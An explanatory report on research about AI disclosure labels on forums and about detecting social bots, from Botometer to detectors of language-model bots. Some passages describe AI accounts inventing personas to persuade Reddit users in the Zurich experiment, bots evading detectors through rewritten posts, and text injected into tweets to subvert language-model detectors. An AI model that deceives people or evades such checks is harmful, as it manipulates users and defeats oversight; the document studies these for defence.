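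As a moderator, Alex increased the number of distinct arguments each person made by 0.23 standard deviations without the label and 0.15 with it, but the difference was not significant. As an ordinary participant, the role that matters most here, Alex had no significant effect with or without a label. There was therefore no clear effect for a label to reduce, and the participant result is little evidence about disclosure. Vuk and colleagues counted arguments and didn't test whether anyone changed their mind.

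*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) came closer to a forum's slower pace, with 221 students posting in nine threads over four days. In threads without AI, 63% of participants got no reply, compared with 27% in threads with generic agents and 21% in threads with agents that had personas. Because the study compared threads with and without agents, it shows what agents can add to a discussion but not what labelling them would change. The persona agents also shared more "personal experiences", the habit a forum's moderators would most want to stop. The experiment with undisclosed AI accounts in a live debating forum can't show the effect of disclosure either, because it had no disclosed condition for comparison.

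### Trust in the person who discloses

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studied people who disclose using AI in their work, on tasks from communications to art. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, disclosure consistently lowered trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. It fell more when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person disclosed it. Writing for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann said it was unclear whether the effect would fade as AI became more common.

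These experiments are about AI-assisted people, so they apply most directly to the Polish boiler owner who used a model to translate their notes. Readers also seem to penalize the author more than the text. In *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, Rae (2024) showed participants human-written content and varied whether it appeared to come from a person, a person with AI help or an AI. Participants felt more negatively about the creator when they thought AI was involved, but did not judge the content differently.

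Some experiments find no loss of trust from disclosure. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (2025), one player received a single message from another and decided how much to trust the sender. Trust didn't differ significantly whether the message came with a disclosure of AI help, a disclosure that the sender wrote it alone, or no disclosure.

Context may explain part of the disagreement. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and said that either a person or an AI had written them. Saying that an AI had written the profiles lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written ones. A forum with some agents is also a mix, so a label is likely to reduce trust more there than on a site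 where everyone is an AI.

The wording of the label also affects how people respond. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. In the first, an AI label lowered ratings of news headlines by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. A label that said "false" lowered them by 9.33 points. In the second, readers assumed that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. When the researchers explained that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft, the label no longer made readers sceptical. A forum that wants members to admit to AI help should therefore let them say what kind, since readers would probably be less sceptical of the boiler owner's post if it were labelled "translated with AI" rather than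 "AI-generated".

### Bargaining with a supposed AI

The disadvantage of being labeled as AI is clearest when people have something to divide. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, placed 2,234 people in groups of three to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds, with real money at stake. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AI.

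In groups with players of both labels, those labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round and those labelled human earned £0.879, a gap of about 18%. When a player labelled human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposal offered 3.33 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI took part in slightly fewer deals, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap was nearly twice as large when most of the group appeared human, as in a human forum.

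Telling some groups that the AI was acting on behalf of a human barely helped. The gap was £0.148 a round, compared with £0.160 when the AI was described as independent. The results don't quite rule out a modest benefit, but operators probably won't get kinder treatment for an agent by saying it represents a person.

Results from other games are mostly similar. Players in *When Trust Collides* (2025) cooperated more with partners they thought were human than with those they thought were language-model agents. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), 73% of participants trusted a human partner with their money and 62% trusted an AI. But when people didn't know which kind of partner they had, expected payoffs were no lower than between known humans. Uncertainty therefore did less harm than a confirmed AI label, which favours agents that don't disclose themselves.

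The penalty may depend on whether people can tell which actions are the AI's. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), group members saw only anonymous totals, and the group's behaviour predicted cooperation while the partner's label did not. Forum vote counts are also anonymous totals.

### Whether unlabelled accounts gain trust

No labelling rule will catch every agent, and readers may take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the post. Research on fact-checking found a similar problem, the implied truth effect, in which people believe headlines without a warning more when other headlines carry one. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, this happens even after researchers explain how the labelling works.

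Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels do the same. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events pictured had happened. Two groups saw a label on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by roughly 0.05. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

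The extra trust can extend to claims that have nothing to do with AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims that came with human-made images. Labeling agents on a forum could therefore help a dishonest person who posts without one.

All these experiments used images or headlines. No published experiment seems to have tested whether labelling some accounts makes readers more confident that the unlabelled ones are human. The effect could be smaller for accounts, because forum members already tend to assume that a person is behind them. It could also do more damage, because a reader who mistakes an account for a human may then assume that a person wrote everything it posts.

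Some extra trust in unlabelled content is reasonable. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' control group, half of the unlabelled images were authentic. In the groups with labels, six of the nine unlabelled images were authentic, so a reader who understood the labels should have trusted the unlabelled ones more. The same applies to a forum where many agents accept a label, since fewer of the unlabelled accounts are then agents. But the agents that remain unlabelled are disproportionately those whose operators want them to pass as human, and readers will be less suspicious of them.

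### What this means for a duty to disclose

The argument from consent holds even if labels don't reduce persuasion, since a member persuaded by an AI might still have preferred not to talk to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to chat for at least two rounds, so the experiment couldn't measure how many would have left. Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining result is further evidence that an AI label passes the materiality test. It also supports the complaint about prejudice, because the supposed AIs were people playing by the same rules. But people don't need a good reason to refuse consent, just as a patient can refuse an operation for a bad reason and the surgeon still has to ask.

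The evidence weakens the argument that labels help readers make the right checks. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's study marked down true headlines as well as false ones, which is no sign of better checking. More informative notices may work better. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which detailed disclosures about AI use and human oversight led news readers to check sources more often, though they also trusted the news less. A forum mainly concerned about manipulation should ask what an agent is there to promote and for whom, because a label that says only "AI" is unlikely to make the agent's arguments less persuasive.

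There is very little evidence on whether labels save forum members time. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI images made people less willing to share a post but had no significant effect on whether they said they would comment or reply. If forum members behave the same way, they will keep spending time on labelled agents, and a forum that wants to save that time will need to limit how often agents can post. The case for keeping a record of each agent's operator doesn't depend on how readers respond to labels.

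The trust penalty also gives operators a reason to hide their agents. People respond less warmly as soon as an operator discloses an agent, but hiding it risks a larger loss of trust if someone exposes it. That risk may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it matters much less to an anonymous operator who can open another account, especially if nobody can reliably tell which accounts are agents.

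## How well did social-bot detection work before language models?

In the decade before ChatGPT, researchers built many tools for telling bots from people. They mainly studied Twitter, which let outsiders download large amounts of data for free. The tools caught crude bots well, but often missed bots made to look human and flagged many people by mistake. Much of their reported success came from tests on accounts that were unusually easy to tell apart.

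The earliest tools used rules of thumb, such as flagging accounts that were new, posted very often, repeated themselves or followed far more accounts than followed them (Ferrara, 2023, *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*). An operator could evade these rules by slowing the bot down or varying its posts, and some busy humans looked like bots. Researchers therefore turned to methods that weigh many signs at once, trace links between accounts or compare the behaviour of whole groups.

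### Scoring one account at a time

Indiana University opened a detector called BotOrNot to the public in May 2014 and later renamed it Botometer. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) reports that the detector had served more than a million requests by early 2016. It became the standard tool in social science. It was a supervised classifier, a program that learns from examples people have already labelled. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) explains how it worked.

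1. The developers collected labelled examples. They began with about 15,000 bots, which the Texas A&M team had caught with its gibberish-posting accounts, and 16,000 human accounts.
2. For each account, the software downloaded up to 200 recent tweets and 100 tweets that mentioned it. It turned these and the profile into 1,150 numbers, or features, such as the account's age, the digits in its name, the gaps between its tweets, the emotional tone of its language and the pattern of its retweets.
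3. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that each ask a series of yes-or-no questions, learned which combinations of features went with the "bot" label.
4. The trained forest gave any new account a score between 0 and 1.
5. Anyone who wanted a yes-or-no answer chose a threshold, often 0.5, and treated every account above it as a bot.

A high score therefore meant that an account resembled the labelled bots. The classifier had no direct evidence of automation.

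Varol and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Their classifier reached 0.95 on the Texas A&M data, but only 0.85 on a newer set of accounts that the team labelled by hand. It mostly gave the older bots scores around 0.9 and the newer ones scores around 0.6. Training on both sets raised the AUC to 0.94, but the new labels were uncertain. The labellers worked from examples without precise instructions, and any two of them agreed on only 75% of accounts on average.

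Ferrara and colleagues had already warned that accuracy might be lower on bots more recent than the Texas A&M collection. For example, *Social Bots* (2017) tested BotOrNot on partly automated accounts built for the study, and the overall score didn't identify any of them as a bot. The accounts looked the same as a random sample of German users in their friendships, networks and timing.

### Links and coordination between accounts

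Graph methods examine who follows or befriends whom and ignore what accounts post. SybilRank, a well-known example from 2012, starts from accounts the platform knows are real and passes "trust" along their links for a few steps. An operator can make a thousand fake accounts befriend one another in minutes, but needs real people to accept links from them. If few do, little trust reaches the fakes, which end up at the bottom of a ranking for staff to check.

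Detecting fake accounts by their social ties works only if real people rarely connect with those accounts. Varol and colleagues cite a study of sophisticated fakes that had built normal-looking ties. Twitter was a particularly hard case, because following a stranger there is easy and people often follow back. Many discussion boards have no follower lists, so a moderator would have to use replies or votes instead.

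Other methods look for accounts that behave too much alike, because a large group of bots with a common goal is harder to disguise than a single bot. One of these methods, "digital DNA", writes each account's history as a string of letters, for instance A for a tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. Software then looks for the longest run of letters that a group of accounts has in common. Accounts that follow the same program may share much longer runs than unrelated people do, and the method flags those accounts as bots.

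However, coordination doesn't prove automation. Fifty volunteers who retweet a candidate at an agreed time may look like fifty bots. And if an operator runs only one account on a forum, these methods have no related accounts to compare it with.

### The DARPA contest

In early 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a four-week contest to find bots on Twitter. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes how six teams searched a recorded set of 7,038 accounts for bots that promoted vaccination. The organisers didn't tell the teams that there were 39. Teams gained a point for each correct guess, lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one, and earned a bonus for finding every bot early.

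The company Sentimetrix won, finding all 39 bots with one wrong guess and 12 days to spare. The University of Southern California took six days longer but made no mistakes. The leading teams found that machine learning wasn't enough alone, because they had too few examples of this kind of bot. Teams also looked for suspicious signs such as stock profile photos and odd grammar. Sentimetrix found its first four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand, then used clustering and network analysis to find 25 more that resembled or were connected to them. These gave it enough examples to train a classifier, which found the last ten. No team found the existing graph methods for detecting fake accounts useful.

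These results show what skilled people can do with good software, but the contest was easier than moderating a forum. The teams knew that there were bots to find and which opinion the bots promoted. A server also told them immediately whether each guess was right, so they could learn from every mistake. Even so, the last-place team made 56 wrong guesses.

### The Rome election bots

In 2014, nearly 1,000 automated Twitter accounts supported a candidate for mayor of Rome. They used stolen photos and invented biographies, and had thousands of followers, most of them real people. They posted a few song lyrics or quotations a day, and whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) studied these accounts and two similar groups, one that advertised a phone app and one that advertised products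 on Amazon.

When the researchers checked the three groups of bots, between 95.2% and 99.6% of the accounts in each group were still on Twitter, compared with 96.5% of a sample of genuine users. Twitter may have known about some of the bots and left them up, so these figures don't measure detection alone. But it had suspended 73.5% of a set of fake followers the researchers bought, so it did act against cruder fakes.

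People did no better. Cresci and colleagues paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, after checking that they could recognise ordinary spambots. At least three people judged each account, and the majority verdict was correct for 91% of the older kind of spambot and 92% of genuine accounts, but only 24% of the new kind of spambot.

The researchers then compared several methods on the Rome bots and the Amazon bots, each mixed with an equal number of genuine accounts.

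| Method | Share of Rome bots caught | Share of Amazon bots caught |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot | 21% | 95% |
| Grouping accounts by similar use of links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 94% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 86% |

BotOrNot's results depended heavily on which bots it was tested on. Digital DNA did well on both groups and wrongly flagged at most 2% of genuine accounts. But the test probably favoured methods that compare accounts, because Cresci and colleagues had also identified the bots by comparing their timelines. Both the labellers and the software would have been more likely to miss a bot that behaved unlike the others.

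*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) traces the same change across the field, from classifiers that judge one account at a time to methods that study groups of accounts without labelled examples. *Detecting Malicious Social Bots* (Cresci, Grimme and colleagues, 2020) links this change to the way bots evolve.

### Why a good detector can flag mostly people

Most of these tests used roughly equal numbers of bots and humans. On a real forum, the share of accounts that are bots (the base rate) may be much lower. A detector that wrongly flags even a small share of humans will then produce many false positives, which lowers its precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots.

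Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, 5% of them bots, and a detector that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans. The detector would flag 450 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 people. Only 450 of the 925 flagged accounts would be bots, a precision of about 49%. The same detector's precision would be very different at other base rates.

| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
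|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

This detector has 95% precision when tested on equal numbers of bots and humans, but on a forum where 1% of accounts are bots, about five in six of its flags would be wrong. To reach 90% precision there, it would have to wrongly flag only about one in a thousand humans, instead of one in twenty.

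Suppose a moderator reviews the 925 flagged accounts from the 5% example and makes errors at the same rates as the detector, but on different accounts. Then 405 bots and about 24 people remain flagged, and precision rises to 94%. The errors are likely to overlap, however, because the same accounts often look odd to both software and people. And if moderators are as poor at recognising disguised bots as Cresci's annotators were, they will clear most of the bots that the detector found. Moderators can still use flags to decide which accounts to review first, but a flag is weak grounds for a ban.

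### Counting the bots on Twitter

The base rate also affects attempts to count bots. In the example with 5% bots, the detector flags 9.25% of all accounts. If only 1% are bots, it still flags 5.85%. Anyone who reports the share of flagged accounts as the share of bots will overestimate in both cases, and will see a fall of about 37% when the share of bots has fallen by four-fifths. Researchers can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates on the population they are studying, but they usually know them only for the test data.

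Varol and colleagues produced the best-known estimate, that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. They used a classifier to score about 14 million active English-language accounts, and counted those above the threshold that had given the highest accuracy on their labelled data. The classifier gave 9% when trained only on the Texas A&M bots and 15% when trained only on the newer, hand-labelled accounts, so the range reflects the choice of training data rather than a margin of error in the usual sense. Twitter had estimated in 2014 that between 5% and 8.5% of its users were bots.

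Varol and colleagues also report that the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of humans in their extended dataset. At that rate, it would have flagged 15% of Twitter accounts even if none were bots. The false-positive rate across Twitter was probably lower, because the hand-labelled set deliberately included many accounts with middling and high scores. Varol and colleagues thought that a bot share of even 15% could be an underestimate, since very sophisticated bots might have fooled the labellers. Their estimate could therefore be too high or too low. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on bots that use language models, still cites it.

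### The false-positive dispute

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots. The sample also included accounts from Botometer's own training data.

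The overall AUC was 0.85. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, in line with the highest estimate for Twitter. The AUC hardly changed, because it doesn't depend on the share of bots, but precision was poor. At the 0.76 threshold used in an earlier study of German politics, 41% of the flagged accounts were human and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human and the tool missed about 90% of the bots.

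Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2% of the self-declared bots scored above the 0.76 threshold on at least one day and below it on another. The same happened to 7.4% of the German politicians but 0.6% of the American ones. Two researchers who collected scores a week apart could therefore get different lists of bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, went further and argued that studies using Botometer had measured little except its mistakes. Part of their argument is about logic:

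1. To sort accounts with as few errors as possible, a classifier has to take into account how common bots are.
2. Choosing a threshold amounts to making an assumption about this.
3. Studies that count the accounts above a threshold are trying to find out how common bots are.
4. So their answer depends on what they assumed at the start.

The circularity matters because the scores of bots and humans overlapped a great deal, so the number of accounts counted as bots depended on the threshold. Researchers chose very different thresholds. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser mention one study that used 0.43 and another that used 0.76.

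Gallwitz and Kreil also reported that Botometer gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5 in April 2018. In May 2019, it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa as bots, but missed 60.7% of the bots listed by Botwiki, a collection of openly automated accounts.

Gallwitz and Kreil's strongest evidence comes from two samples of flagged accounts that they checked by hand. Keller and Klinger had found that 9.9% of the accounts following German parties during the 2017 election campaign were social bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, Botometer flagged 51.8% of the followers. They checked every 2,500th flagged account on a sorted list, 109 in all, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, and others had been inactive for a long time.

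The other sample came from a team that studied tweets about vaccines, the only team to share its list of supposed bots. Of the 121 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 belonged to people or organisations and showed no sign of automation. They included a paediatrician in California and a medical student in Rwanda, both using their real names. The other five, including a feed of Dutch research jobs, were partly or fully automated but harmless.

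This is convincing evidence that most of the flags in those studies were wrong, but it doesn't show that there were no bots. Finding none in a sample of 109 is compatible with up to about 3% of the flagged accounts, or roughly 7,000, being bots. Eleven more accounts in the vaccine sample no longer existed, and some may have been bots that Twitter had removed. Cresci's annotators also inspected accounts one by one, and they missed most of the Rome bots. Gallwitz and Kreil write that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, but the Rome accounts seem to fit their definition, since those accounts posed as people and automatically promoted a politician.

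### How the developers replied

Botometer's developers never claimed the tool was perfect, and they defended it partly by saying that researchers had misused it. According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, the original BotOrNot paper warned that its accuracy figures would overestimate future performance because the training data was old. Botometer's website also advised against picking an arbitrary threshold and calling every account above it a bot. Many published studies used such thresholds anyway, probably because researchers needed a number and the tool offered no other simple way to get one.

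Botometer's developers also added a "complete automation probability", which adjusts the score for a base rate of 15% bots. This was a sensible way to account for bots being rare, but many false positives remained. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the measure at a threshold from another published study, 45% of the flagged accounts were human. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the 15% came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

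In reply to the German findings, the developers suggested that some of the politicians' accounts might have been partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians the tool had wrongly flagged and found one such account, which automatically copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

The developers' most substantial response was to improve Botometer. They added a warning that scores for inactive accounts might be inaccurate. In version 4, they replaced the single classifier with several specialised ones, each trained on one type of bot, such as spammers or fake followers. Version 4 had an AUC of 0.99, according to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a later study that used it. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that version 4 was better overall, but thought their concerns about other languages and changes over time still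 applied. They still considered Botometer useful if researchers checked its results by hand.

A detector's results could also improve because its developers added the critics' examples to the training data. Between April 2018 and May 2019, the share of Congress members whom Botometer flagged as bots fell from 47% to 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added those accounts as examples of humans. If so, the improvement is little evidence that the tool had become better at classifying other accounts, such as those of city councillors.

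### Simple rules that beat the benchmarks

A high AUC also means less if the test is easy. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) examined the datasets of labelled accounts used to train and compare Twitter bot detectors. They replaced complex models with decision trees that had at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. On most datasets, the trees' accuracy was within five percentage points of the best published result.

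In the dataset that Cresci and colleagues released with their 2017 study, a single question separated bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One question that worked was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". Cresci and co-authors later clarified that the human examples came from a project on natural disasters, which had replied to people who mentioned earthquakes and asked them for details. Those who answered went into the dataset as verified humans. A detector trained on these accounts could therefore classify almost all of them correctly by learning which ones had mentioned earthquakes.

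Other datasets had similar flaws. In one from 2020, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account was 82% accurate, compared with 87% for the best published model. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled every verified account as human. In the Texas A&M data, which had trained the first version of BotOrNot, an account's creation date was an important clue. Few of the spam accounts were more than a month old when the researchers caught them, perhaps because Twitter suspended spammers quickly.

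To test whether detection rules learned from some datasets work on others, Hays and colleagues trained models on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans correctly identified. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 52% and 57% on six of the ten datasets. The highest scores, up to 84%, occurred when datasets shared accounts or the same research group had collected them.

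The models in this test used only a few basic features, such as numbers of followers and tweets, so a detector with more features might have worked somewhat better on other datasets. Hays and colleagues thought this implausible, since a few simple rules already captured most of what could be learned from each dataset. They didn't test Botometer itself, but they examined the idea behind version 4, that each dataset represents a general type of bot. Simple rules could identify which of seven datasets a spambot came from with a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with less than 15% for guessing. A classifier trained on one collection of spammers may therefore fail on another.

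Researchers still use many of these accounts. Wang and colleagues trained their detector partly on a dataset whose human examples came from Botometer's collections from 2017 to 2019. A model trained on such data might learn to recognise old accounts instead of human ones.

### After free Twitter data ended

Almost all of this work depended on Twitter's API, the interface that let outside software request data. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free access. Collecting tweets at the scale research required soon became too expensive for most universities. Botometer could no longer score live accounts, and its site became an archive of old results.

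The change hurt the critics as much as the developers. Cresci and colleagues had used the API's error codes to find out which bots Twitter had suspended. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had requested new scores every night, and Gallwitz and Kreil had downloaded more than half a million followers of German parties. Since 2023, few outsiders have been able to afford such checks on current accounts. They can still read individual profiles, but that can't show how often a detector is wrong across a whole platform.

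Platforms see much more than researchers did, even when researchers could get data for free. They know which devices and network addresses an account logs in from, the email address or phone number behind it, and what it reads without posting. If fifty accounts that praise the same product all log in from one machine, the platform can connect them. These records are better for linking accounts to one another than for showing whether a person or an agent is typing, because an agent that runs on its operator's own computer may use the same connection as the operator.

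Outsiders also have no way to check how well platforms use this information. Hays and colleagues note that platforms keep their detection systems secret and may have an incentive to misrepresent how many bots they have. When Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company put bots at less than 5% of the users it could earn money from, and Musk insisted the true figure was much higher. Nobody outside the company had the data to settle the argument. Removal figures, such as those Reddit publishes, aren't enough to settle such disputes either, because they leave out the bots a platform missed and don't show how many of the removed accounts belonged to people.

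## Can detectors find agents that adapt?

Detectors can often find bots that use language models when the operator is careless or runs many similar accounts. They do much worse against adaptive bots, which change their behaviour, or have it changed by their operators, so that detectors stop recognising them. Most published detection scores come from one captured botnet, from simulations or from old accounts whose posts researchers rewrote, so they are poor evidence of how many undisclosed agents go unnoticed on real forums.

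### The fox8 botnet

The best-documented real case is fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts described by Yang and Menczer (2023) in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They named it after one of the websites it promoted. The accounts used stolen selfies, posted about cryptocurrencies and linked to three dubious news sites. They appear to have used ChatGPT to write tweets and replies.

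The operator's software exposed the accounts by accident when ChatGPT refused some requests with a stock apology and the software posted the apology as a tweet. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an AI language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They checked 100 by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three sites, and a search for those links uncovered the whole network.

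About 81% of the 1,205 tweets that revealed the bots came from requests for harmful content, which OpenAI's rules forbid. The clue therefore depended on the provider's safeguards and on an operator who didn't check the bots' posts. Yang and Menczer expected later operators to filter out such tweets or use models without safeguards.

Without the slips, the usual tools would have missed the network. Botometer, the standard bot detector, flagged almost none of the accounts. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, gave scores near zero even to the tweets in which the bots called themselves AI language models.

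OpenAI's own text detector looked more promising, but it also gave high scores to many accounts that didn't look suspicious. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated the bots from an equal number of human accounts. That threshold flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 random accounts that had tweeted in May 2023. They inspected the 250 highest scorers, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the rest had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen".

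The links between the accounts were a better clue. The bots followed one another, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged replies as two accounts in a comparison group. A moderator looking at one account at a time would not have noticed this pattern.

### Language models on both sides

Language models can also help detect bots. *What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that uses them to examine different kinds of information about an account separately. A model trained specifically for the task beat the best earlier systems by 9%, according to the University of Washington. The team also used language models to disguise bots, which reduced detectors' performance by up to 29.6% and made the detectors' confidence estimates less reliable. The team tested these disguises by altering bots' records from existing research datasets,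 not on a live platform.

TRACE-Bot, which Wang and colleagues released in April 2026, is a recent attempt to improve the detectors. It works in four steps.

1. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, converts the text of an account's profile into numbers.
2. As in digital DNA, the software writes the account's history as a string of letters, then compresses it. A repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one.
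3. Two AI-text detectors score each tweet, and the software records the average, the spread and the extremes.
4. A small neural network combines all this with other profile data, such as follower counts, and decides whether the account is a bot.

TRACE-Bot was 98.46% accurate on a dataset of the fox8 bots and an equal number of human accounts. It was 97.50% accurate on bots from *BotSim* (2025), simulated accounts that language models ran in a controlled environment. Only the first test used real undisclosed bots, and they all came from a single network.

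Wang and colleagues also tested each kind of information separately, and the results make the full system's scores less impressive. Profile data alone matched the full system on fox8 and beat it on the simulated bots, with 99% accuracy. The tweets alone gave 82% on fox8 and 80% on the simulated bots. The pattern of tweets, retweets and replies alone gave 88% on fox8 but only 55% on the simulated bots.

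Many fox8 profiles mentioned cryptocurrency, and the human accounts came from collections made years before ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues split the accounts at random, so the detector was trained on 60% of the botnet and then tested on other members of it. Such a detector would help a platform that has already caught most of a network find the rest, but the test is weak evidence that TRACE-Bot could find a different operator's agents, especially on a discussion board where most profiles are blank. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only English-language Twitter data.

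Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, studied how detectors perform when a bot's operator tries to evade them. They used three small open language models to classify 2,000 accounts, half of them bots, from a Twitter dataset published in 2021. The models judged each account from its profile and tweets. Before any attack, Llama was right about 91% of accounts and Gemma about 89%. Mistral classified nearly every account as human and did little better than guessing.

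The researchers tried two kinds of attack. In the first, a language model rewrote a bot's tweets to look more legitimate. The most effective rewriting method lowered Llama's average accuracy to 81% and Gemma's to 57%. In the second, they added text to the tweets to interfere with the detector's instructions. This lowered Gemma's average accuracy from 89% to 47%, about what random guessing would achieve on an evenly split dataset. Llama's fell almost as far.

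The second attack works only because the detector is a language model that reads what the suspect has written. It wouldn't work on a detector that counts followers or compares login times, because that kind of detector has no instructions to interfere with. The 48% figure is therefore a reason not to let a language model moderate on its own, but it doesn't measure how well agents can hide from detectors in general.

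Orenstein and Birman's defence is an ensemble of models that first vote on whether someone has tampered with an account's text. If the vote indicates tampering, the detector receives extra instructions that warn it about manipulation before it classifies the account. The attacks had cut average accuracy from 90% to 73%, and the ensemble raised it to 86%. However, the researchers chose the ensemble's members based on which defences had worked best against these same attacks, and they tested the defences against only the simplest kind of rewriting. An operator who studied the ensemble and then changed tactics would be a harder test.

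The ensemble also wrongly flagged 13% of humans. On the forum in the earlier example, where 5% of accounts are bots, about three in four of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

Accuracy also fell without any attack. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the basic test about six months later, Llama's accuracy had dropped by six percentage points and Gemma's by ten, perhaps because the models had been updated. A forum that relies on such a detector would have to keep testing it. None of the accounts in this study were live agents, and the dataset is older than ChatGPT.

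### The University of Zurich experiment

The most informative test in a real forum took place from November 2024 to March 2025, when researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community with nearly four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The experiment broke the community's ban on undisclosed AI, and the researchers told neither its members nor its moderators what they were doing.

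*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' draft paper, describes software that assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the poster's history. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the community's style. The software produced 16 candidate replies, and another model chose the best.

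A researcher reviewed every comment before it appeared, so these were agents with approval, as defined earlier. The experiment can't show how a fully autonomous agent would have performed.

The accounts made 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analyzed only the 478 that remained on the site.

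| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Other users | 3% | 2–3% |

According to the draft, AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but this comparison wasn't randomized. The human figure covers direct replies from anyone who chose to comment, however little effort they made. Each AI comment was the best of 16 candidates, on a post that software had judged answerable without recent news. The three AI conditions were randomly assigned, so they can be compared fairly, and personal information made almost no difference to persuasiveness.

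The AI accounts could also lie about themselves. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison quotes planned instructions that let the models make up a persona and past experiences. He points out that the result may show only that debaters, human or AI, who invent personal stories beat those who stick to the truth.

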